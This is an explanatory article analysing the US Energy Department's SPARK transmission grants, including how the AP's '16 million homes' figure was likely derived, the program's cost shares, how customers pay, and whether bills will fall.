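The selection process may also have pushed the total up. The law firm Perkins Coie told possible applicants that the Department of Energy would favor projects with "substantial new transfer capability". Reviewers who prefer large predicted gains will choose many projects that are better, but also some whose engineers were too optimistic. According to its notice, the department plans to analyze data from the funded projects, and Grid Resilience recipients can use grant money for equipment that measures the transfer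 capability they actually achieve. This data could show which predictions were too high.

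## How 23 gigawatts became 16 million homes

The Associated Press (AP) reported that 23 gigawatts is enough to power 16 million homes. Neither the AP nor the Department of Energy appears to have published the calculation. Dividing 23 gigawatts by 16 million homes gives about 1.44 kilowatts per home. That is about a fifth more than an American home uses on average over a year, but far less than a Texas home uses when demand peaks.

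### Where the figure came from

Daly (2026) wrote *The Energy Department to spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more power* before the announcement, using program details that the AP had obtained early. The article includes the phrase "enough to power 16 million homes", which Levy and Daly kept in the version they filed that evening. Neither version names a source for the figure.

The Department of Energy did not give a number of homes in its own summary of the awards, which appears in its release and on its program page.

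The lack of a named source for the homes figure might suggest that the reporters did the conversion themselves, but the evidence is weak because they also didn't name a source in that sentence for the 23 gigawatts, which certainly came from the department. The homes figure could have been in the program details that the AP obtained, or an official could have supplied it separately.

In October, the department announced a separate award for TVA and said those projects, which would add about 2.5 gigawatts, would help ensure reliable power for 2.58 million families and businesses. At the AP's rate, 2.5 gigawatts would supply only about 1.7 million homes. The department was probably counting the customers in the areas the projects serve, so it's unclear from that figure whether it had a method for converting gigawatts into homes.

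### Which assumption gives 16 million

Dividing the capacity by the number of homes gives the demand that the AP's figure implies:

23,000,000 kilowatts / 16,000,000 homes ≈ 1.44 kilowatts per home

Dividing 23 gigawatts among 16 million homes gives each about 1.44 kilowatts, or about 12,600 kilowatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. At that rate, one megawatt is enough for about 700 homes.

The average home uses less than that. In its April 2025 outlook, the department's statistical agency, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), put average purchases at 10,457 kilowatt-hours per residential customer in 2024 and forecast 10,513 for 2026. Both work out to an average of about 1.2 kilowatts, so 23 gigawatts would be enough for about 19 million homes. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024) gives an older average of 10,791 kilowatt-hours for 2022, which works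 out to 18.7 million homes, still well above the AP's figure.

Summer use does reproduce the AP's figure. From July to September 2024, the average customer bought 3,184 kilowatt-hours, according to EIA. Those three months have 2,208 hours, so

3,184 kilowatt-hours / 2,208 hours ≈ 1.44 kilowatts

and 23 gigawatts would be enough for 15.9 million homes. EIA's forecasts for the summers of 2025 and 2026 give 15.7 million, which also rounds to 16 million. With the last three months of 2024, when homes used the least, the answer would be almost 22 million.

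The AP's figure is consistent with average summer use, but it may have been calculated another way. Because 16 million is a round number, any rate between about 675 and 715 homes per megawatt would produce it. Using the yearly average and assuming that the new capacity would be 83 percent full gives the same result. So does starting from the "more than 20 gigawatts" that Assistant Secretary Catherine Jereza mentioned, since dividing 20 gigawatts by EIA's average for 2022 gives 16.2 million homes.

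### Average and peak demand

The choice between average and peak demand matters much more than the choice of year. When demand peaks, many homes run air conditioners or heaters at once, and each home needs several times its average power.

ERCOT's *Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates that one megawatt serves about 250 residential customers during peak hours in Texas, where ERCOT runs most of the grid. That is 4 kilowatts each, and at that rate 23 gigawatts would serve 5.75 million homes. ERCOT's *Fact Sheet* (2022) used a more cautious figure of 200 homes per megawatt. Granted AI's *DOE Just Released $1.9 Billion for Grid Upgrades*, a blog post for grant applicants, uses a rule of roughly 750,000 homes per gigawatt, which is close to homes' average use.

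| Basis | Kilowatts per home | Homes per megawatt | Homes for 23 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 2024 (EIA) | 1.19 | 840 | 19.3 million |
| Rule of thumb (Granted AI) | 1.33 | 750 | 17.3 million |
| Average for July–September 2024 (EIA) | 1.44 | 693 | 15.9 million |
| Texas peak, 2025 figure (ERCOT) | 4.0 | 250 | 5.8 million |
| Texas peak, 2022 figure (ERCOT) | 5.0 | 200 | 4.6 million |

A home can briefly use much more than 4 or 5 kilowatts, for example when its air conditioner, oven and clothes dryer are all on. But homes don't all do this at the same time. If one home in ten is running a 5-kilowatt dryer, dryers add an average of only half a kilowatt per home. Grid operators therefore plan for the combined demand of all homes at the busiest hour, which is lower than the sum of each home's maximum.

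Texas is hotter than most of the country, so ERCOT's figures probably overstate peak demand per home nationally. Neighboring Louisiana has similar summers, and its customers bought an average of 14,774 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, the most of any state, according to EIA. That averages about 1.7 kilowatts, so ERCOT's newer peak figure is about 2.4 times Louisiana's average. If the same ratio held nationally, a typical home would need about 2.8 kilowatts at peak, and 23 gigawatts would be enough for about 8 million homes. This estimate is rough because demand peaks on winter mornings in some regions and on summer afternoons in others.

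Homes that buy little electricity over a year can still have a high peak demand. Hawaii's customers bought the least in 2022, 6,178 kilowatt-hours each, partly because many homes there have solar panels. EIA's household survey for 2020 put actual use in Hawaii at 7,976 kilowatt-hours per home, while customers bought only 6,446. A home with panels but no battery still needs the grid after sunset, when it may be using the most power.

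The peak figure is safer for planning. Sixteen million homes each using 4 kilowatts at once would need 64 gigawatts, nearly three times what the department expects SPARK to make available.

### Why homes are a poor measure of line capacity

Converting megawatts into homes makes more sense for a power plant. The plant's owner can estimate how much energy it will generate in a year and divide by what a home uses. A similar calculation for a line needs to include how much of the capacity is in use:

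homes = C × u / d

C is the added capacity and d is the average demand of one home, both in kilowatts, and u is the average fraction of the added capacity in use. Dividing 23 gigawatts by household demand sets u to 1, as if the added capacity were full every hour of the year. At that level of use, it would carry about 201 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 5 percent of the electricity that US customers bought in 2024, based on EIA figures.

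The added capacity would carry extra power only while the lines are congested. If they were congested a fifth of the time, and the added capacity were full throughout those hours, it would carry about 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 3.8 million average homes use. A fifth is only an illustration, since some lines are congested almost daily and others only after a failure elsewhere.

The AP's comparison also assumes that power plants can supply enough electricity to use all the added capacity. If the plants feeding the upgraded lines together had only 10 gigawatts to spare in a given hour, the other 13 gigawatts of added capacity would go unused.

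Even when the extra power flows, it may not serve additional homes. Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts and gets 600 over a full line and 400 from an expensive plant nearby. After an upgrade, it might get 900 over the line and only 100 from the local plant. The line would then carry 300 megawatts more, or enough for about 209,000 homes at the AP's rate, but the city would have the same number of homes with power as before, and only the cost of supplying them would have changed.

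Homes are also unlikely to be the main new customers. EIA's sales figures imply that the country had about 142 million residential customers in 2024 and would gain about 2.4 million by 2026. At that pace, adding 16 million would take about 13 years. EIA expected homes to account for less than a quarter of the growth in electricity sales over those two years, and commercial and industrial customers for nearly all the rest. Its commercial category includes most data centers.

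The department lists SPARK in *Powering America's AI Future*, its collection of resources for the data center industry. A 400-megawatt data center uses as much power as about 330,000 average homes, and 23 gigawatts would be enough for 57 such data centers. The choice between average and peak demand matters less here than it does for homes, because a data center's demand is fairly steady. But the comparison still assumes that the lines can deliver all 23 gigawatts where the data centers are.

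Homes can still give a sense of scale. Granted AI used them to convey how much power OpenAI's planned data centers would need, without implying that the power would go to homes. The AP's wording is easier to misread, because power lines do serve homes and "enough to power" sounds like a new supply for them.

### The claim about 100 million Americans

The Department of Energy also says in the announcement that the projects will improve reliability and lower electricity costs for approximately 100 million Americans. Levy and Daly attributed this claim to officials and softened it slightly, writing that the upgrades "could" do so.

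The 100 million people are not just the residents of the 16 million homes, who would number about 40 million at the American average of about 2.5 people per household. The two figures are compatible because a customer can benefit from an upgrade without using any of the added capacity. In the city example, replacing 300 megawatts of expensive local power could lower the wholesale price for everyone there, though household bills also depend on who pays for the upgrade.

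The department doesn't explain in its summary how it counted the 100 million. Officials may have added up the populations that the recipients serve, or included everyone in the surrounding electricity markets. Either count would depend on where the projects are, while the AP's number depends on how many gigawatts they add. If the same 31 projects added half as much capacity, the AP's number would fall to 8 million homes, but the 100 million might not change.

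## Who pays the $5.25 billion, and what the federal share changes

Utilities and other recipients would pay $3.35 billion of SPARK's $5.25 billion, and most of that will eventually come from their customers. The Department of Energy would pay the other $1.9 billion, or about 36 percent. Household bills will fall only if the upgrades save customers more than customers pay for them. That depends partly on whether utilities would have made the same upgrades without federal money.

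### How the reported totals fit together

The Department of Energy gave both parts of the total in its September release, but it also wrote that the projects "will receive $5.25 billion in total", which makes the recipients' own money sound like part of a grant.

Some headlines also wrongly attribute the whole $5.25 billion to the government. *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid* (Amir, 2026), a TechRadar article, does so in its headline, but its summary line correctly puts the department's part at "nearly $2 billion of federal money". *US DoE plans to invest $5.25bn in 31 electricity grid upgrades* (Mishra, 2026) also presents the total as the department's investment. The "almost $2 billion" that Levy and Daly reported is the federal part, rounded up.

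Enerdata gives the correct total of $5.25 billion but puts the recipients' share at $2.35 billion. Adding the $1.9 billion of federal money to that share gives only $4.25 billion, so the $2.35 billion figure is probably a typing error.

The federal money had already been appropriated. According to Latitude Media (2026), the department committed $7.06 billion of GRIP's $10.5 billion to 105 projects in 2023 and 2024, and SPARK uses part of the remainder.

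### Other grid funding announced in October

The department made several more grid announcements in October 2026, and it is easy to add them to SPARK by mistake.

| Date | Announcement | Federal money | Part of SPARK's $1.9 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Selection of the Three Corners Connector | Probably up to $250 million | Yes |
| 13 October | 84 TVA projects | $250 million | No |
| 16 October | Line upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | No |
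| 20 October | Grants to states, territories and tribes | About $967 million | No |
| 30 October | Call for grid equipment manufacturing projects | Over $230 million | No |

The four separate announcements total about $1.5 billion. Adding them to SPARK would raise its apparent federal funding by almost 80 percent. Treating Three Corners as extra money would count it twice, because Pattanaik reported that the department had chosen it for SPARK negotiations.

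TVA's $250 million can't be a SPARK grant, because TVA could lead a SPARK application only under Grid Resilience, where the Department of Energy planned to give no more than $100 million to any one project. The distinction is harder to see because the department also gave a combined figure of $329.8 million for TVA, which includes $79.8 million from SPARK.

The Virginia project resembles a SPARK project, but its money comes from the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government support industries it considers essential to national defense. Virginia Energy, a state agency, would work with the utility Appalachian Power to install advanced conductors and dynamic line ratings on existing lines over 48 months. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) puts the added capacity at 290 megawatts, which doesn't count toward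 SPARK's 23 gigawatts. If the project gets the full $50 million, the federal cost will be about $172,000 per megawatt, about twice SPARK's average of $83,000.

The grants of 20 October are separate from SPARK's Grid Resilience category, despite the similar name. They come from the Grid Resilience State and Tribal Formula Grant program, which divides its money among states, territories and tribes by formula rather than by competition, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Investments to Strengthen America's Power Grid* (2026). The last announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026), is for manufacturing and had no recipients yet.

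(The web pages for the releases of 13, 16 and 20 October also carry a publication date of 8 October in their code, so search results may show the wrong date.)

### The three categories and their cost shares

In its funding notice, the Department of Energy divided the money among three categories, each with its own applicants and limits.

| Category | Who could lead a project | Federal money | Expected size of each grant | Recipient's minimum share |
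|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience | Utilities and other grid companies | $427 million | $10–100 million | 50% (25% for small utilities) |
| Smart Grid | Companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments, tribes | $614 million | $10–50 million | 50% |
| Grid Innovation | States, tribes, local governments, utility commissions | $862 million | $100–250 million | 50% |

These amounts total $1.903 billion. The four state agencies' $810 million would use nearly all of the Grid Innovation money, leaving $52 million, which is less than the smallest grant the department expected to make in that category.

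The 2021 law describes the recipient's part of a Grid Resilience project as a match, which is a percentage of the federal grant. With a 100 percent match, the recipient adds a dollar for every federal dollar and pays half of the total cost. A small utility has to match only a third of its grant, so with a $30 million grant it would add $10 million, or 25 percent of the $40 million total.

The law sets aside 30 percent of the Grid Resilience money, about $128 million, for small utilities. A utility counts as small if it sells no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 380,000 average homes use. The department expected to give these utilities three to six grants.

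The law also limits a Grid Resilience grant to the amount the recipient spent over the previous three years on making disruptions rarer or less severe. If PPL applied in that category, as seems likely, it must have spent at least $71.5 million on such work.

Recipients generally can't pay their part with other federal grants, loans from the department or money they have already counted toward another federal project. They also can't count income they expect to earn after the project ends, but they can borrow from private lenders and use that income to repay the loan.

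### Why recipients pay more than half

The recipients plan to pay $1.45 billion more than the federal government's $1.9 billion. Colorado's project accounts for about half of that difference. Of its $1.2 billion cost, $950 million would come from nonfederal sources, $700 million more than the federal share.

Recipients would pay close to the minimum share of the smaller projects with published totals. TVA and EPRI would each pay about half of their project's cost, and Pitch Aeronautics and its partners would pay 51 percent. Excluding Colorado, the federal share of the whole program rises from 36 to about 41 percent. If Oklahoma's grant is for Three Corners, it could explain much of why the share is still below half, because a 300-mile direct-current line with two converter stations would probably cost far more than $500 million.

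The $250 million limit on grants is the likely reason, because a state with a billion-dollar project has to find most of the money elsewhere. PPL's grant is well below the limit for its category, so its project is more likely to cost close to the minimum of $143 million than the nearly $200 million that the program's average would suggest.

The 2024 GRIP selections fit the same pattern. The federal share was about 22 percent in the August batch, which included large new lines. It was nearly half in the October batch of mostly smaller projects, according to Department of Energy figures.

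### How customers pay for the recipients' part

A for-profit utility pays for an upgrade with money from shareholders and lenders, then recovers it from customers over the life of the equipment. Regulators let it charge for the gradual wear of the equipment, called depreciation, and for a return on the money it has not yet recovered:

yearly charge = depreciation + (unrecovered investment × allowed return)

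Suppose a utility spends $100 million on an upgrade that lasts 40 years, and regulators allow an overall return of 7.5 percent. In the first year customers pay $2.5 million in depreciation and $7.5 million in return, or $10 million in total. The return shrinks as the utility recovers its investment. Over 40 years, customers pay about $254 million, plus taxes and maintenance.

A federal grant reduces these charges because regulators normally don't let a utility recover money it never spent. If the department pays half, the utility's investment is $50 million and customers pay $5 million in the first year.

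FERC sets the rates for most transmission lines that for-profit utilities own. Many of these utilities use a formula that updates their rates every year, so the cost of a new investment can reach customers' bills soon after the line enters service. Cooperatives, city-owned utilities and TVA have no shareholders, but they still recover construction costs and interest from customers. A private developer such as Grid United may instead sell the right to use its line, and the buyers would pass the cost on to their customers.

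If all the recipients recovered their $3.35 billion on the terms in the example, customers would pay about $335 million in the first year. Without the federal $1.9 billion, they would pay about $525 million for the same projects. These figures are rough because sensors wear out sooner than wires and returns differ among utilities.

### Whether the upgrades depend on the grants

Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters he didn't know whether the projects would have happened without federal funding. Levy and Daly report that he said the recipients had been considering many of them before the department offered the grants but hadn't "quite pulled the trigger".

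Many recipients probably already had plans, because applicants had only three weeks after the call to choose lines, find partners and estimate costs for their concept papers. The department also preferred projects that could begin quickly. These are often the projects a utility has already studied and is therefore most likely to build even without federal money.

A grant changes a utility's decision only if the upgrade is worth less to its customers than the full cost but more than the share the utility would pay. Suppose an upgrade costs $100 million and the department offers to pay half. The offer matters only if the upgrade is worth between $50 million and $100 million. Above that range the utility should build it even without the grant, and below it the utility shouldn't build it even with the grant. For Colorado's project the range is proportionally narrower, from $950 million to $1.2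 billion, because the grant covers only about a fifth of the cost.

An upgrade in that range costs more than it is worth to the utility's own customers, but it may be worthwhile for the country if people elsewhere also benefit. That is a good argument for subsidizing connections between grids, since customers in Colorado have little reason to pay for protecting Texans from blackouts, and the two states' regulators may not agree on how to divide the bill. The argument is weaker for a line whose benefits stay within one utility's territory.

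Grants can also make an upgrade happen sooner. The department expects the Virginia project to add capacity one to four years faster than conventional upgrades would, although it attributes this to the technology, not the grant. If a utility would otherwise have built a SPARK project in 2032, the grant might bring two more years of lower congestion.

To avoid paying for work that utilities would do anyway, the Department of Energy required Grid Resilience projects to be "supplemental to existing or planned" reliability work. Elsewhere in the same notice, it set a looser test, allowing projects to "replace or supplement" existing efforts. In its webinar slides, the department also told applicants to describe how federal funding would affect their projects. Those answers would help show whether utilities would have done the work without federal money, but the department doesn't appear to have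 published them.

Utilities also replace wires without SPARK. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Boosts T&D Overhauls with SPARK Investments* puts the US reconductoring and rebuilding projects the company tracks at more than $15 billion. Some SPARK projects may be on that list, but even if all of them were, nearly $10 billion of work would remain. The case that grants are needed is probably stronger for GETs, which many utilities have never used.

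### Why a utility may prefer to build

A for-profit utility earns money on what it invests, so it can earn less by choosing a cheaper solution. Suppose it can relieve a congested line with a $50 million rebuild or with $2 million of sensors. If shareholders provide half the money and regulators allow them a 10 percent profit on their share, the rebuild earns $2.5 million in its first year and the sensors earn $100,000. Customers get most of the savings from lower congestion, so those savings don't make up for the utility's smaller profit.

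The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. It applies when regulators allow a higher profit than investors would need to provide the money. Utilities also have other reasons for caution, since they take the blame if an overloaded line fails but rarely if their customers pay too much for congestion.

Julia Selker, head of the WATT Coalition, a trade association for GETs, told Levy and Daly that US utilities lag behind European ones in using the technologies, despite earlier federal spending to develop and test them. She called the SPARK projects and the size of the investment significant. Her members sell this equipment, but the lag she described is consistent with utilities earning too little from it.

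The industry disagrees that it is neglecting new technology. Drew Maloney, chief executive of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents for-profit utilities, told the reporters that US utilities make a "significant investment" in new technologies each year to strengthen the grid and make outages less frequent. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a utility can spend heavily on new technology and still choose the more expensive kinds. PPL, a for-profit company that adopted dynamic line ratings before SPARK existed, is a better counterexample. Utilities can also argue that sensors don't provide firm capacity on hot, still days, so a rebuild may be the right choice for a new data center even if nobody earns extra from it.

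SPARK makes GETs cheaper but doesn't remove the incentive to build. If the department pays half the cost of $2 million in sensors, the utility's first-year profit falls from $100,000 to $50,000, because shareholders earn nothing on the federal half. The grant may still persuade a utility that worries about the cost to customers, or a regulator who doubts the technology. It also gives operators experience with the equipment.

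Regulators could address the incentive by letting utilities keep part of the savings. PPL's David Quire estimated savings of $23 million a year from dynamic ratings. A utility allowed to keep a quarter of that would earn $5.75 million, more than twice the profit on the $50 million rebuild. But regulators would have to measure the savings reliably, and the conflicting figures for PPL show how hard that is.

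### Whether bills will fall

The department says the projects will lower electricity costs for about 100 million Americans but doesn't say by how much. If the utilities would have built everything anyway, the grants would reduce customers' charges by about $190 million in the first year, or about $1.90 for each of those 100 million people. They would also help fund the grants through their taxes.

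If the projects would not have gone ahead without the grants, they will add about $335 million to customers' bills in the first year. Bills will fall overall only if the upgrades save customers more than that, or an average of about $11 million per project.

Quire's $23 million suggests that some projects can manage this. GridLab's estimate for Indiana Michigan Power, several million dollars a year, is less encouraging. Savings of that size could easily cover a small sensor project but not Colorado's project, whose $950 million from other sources would cost customers about $95 million in the first year. The Colorado project would need large savings from trading power between the grids or from avoiding blackouts.

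The department listed a payback period of ten years or less among the benefits that applicants could claim. If all 31 projects recovered their full $5.25 billion in ten years, they would save $525 million a year. After the $335 million in charges, customers would be $190 million better off, or about 40 cents a month for a household of two and a half people. The benefit would grow as the charges declined. However, applicants didn't have to promise a ten-year payback. Smart Grid applicants had to show measurable savings for customers, while those in the other two categories could qualify by supporting new demand or improving reliability.

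Lower congestion also doesn't automatically reduce bills. In most US wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed in an area sets the price for all the power sold there. Suppose that in the earlier example of a city that uses 1,000 megawatts, distant power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and power from the local plant costs $50.

| Power arriving over the line | Price in the city | Customers pay per hour | Congestion charges collected | Cost if customers get those charges back |
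|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | $50 | $50,000 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| 900 MW | $50 | $50,000 | $18,000 | $32,000 |
| 1,000 MW | $30 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

The upgrade from 600 to 900 megawatts saves $6,000 an hour in generating costs. But the local plant still has to run, so the price stays at $50. It falls only when the line can carry all 1,000 megawatts. The grid operator collects the difference between what customers pay and what generators receive, and passes it to companies that hold rights to it. Many are utilities that return the money to customers. Customers save the full $6,000 if the holders return all of it and nothing if they return none.

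In this example, congestion charges rise from $12,000 to $18,000 even though power becomes cheaper to supply, so a drop in those charges is a poor measure of savings. Customers near the distant plants may pay slightly more because those plants now have more buyers.

Savings from an upgrade may be hard to notice because bills could still rise, but by less than they would have without it. Levy and Daly report that electricity bills are rising faster than inflation in many parts of the country.

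### The timetable

As of early December 2026, the Department of Energy still listed the awards as expected between October 2026 and January 2027, and it doesn't appear to have announced a signed SPARK agreement. The department wasn't behind schedule yet, but it had less than two months to finish most of the negotiations on time.

Three former department officials told Latitude Media in the spring that the schedule would be hard to meet, and one called it "literally insane". SPARK allowed about six weeks between concept papers and full applications, compared with up to four months in the first GRIP round, which drew more than 700 concept papers. The department chose its projects in September, only a month later than planned.

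Two of the officials were more worried about what would happen after the selections. They said the department was letting projects selected under other programs languish, and they questioned whether its smaller staff could pay out SPARK money at a normal pace. That concern remains unresolved after the September selections, because the department pays recipients only after they sign agreements and begin work.

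Projects have up to 48 months, so the last ones could finish as late as January 2031. Wright's hope for some gains this winter is optimistic, because a recipient that signs in January would have only a few weeks of cold weather left to install sensors, test them and connect them to its control room. Even FirstEnergy's small test won't start until early 2027. Utilities that had already bought equipment could move faster, but their upgrades are also the least likely to depend on the grants.
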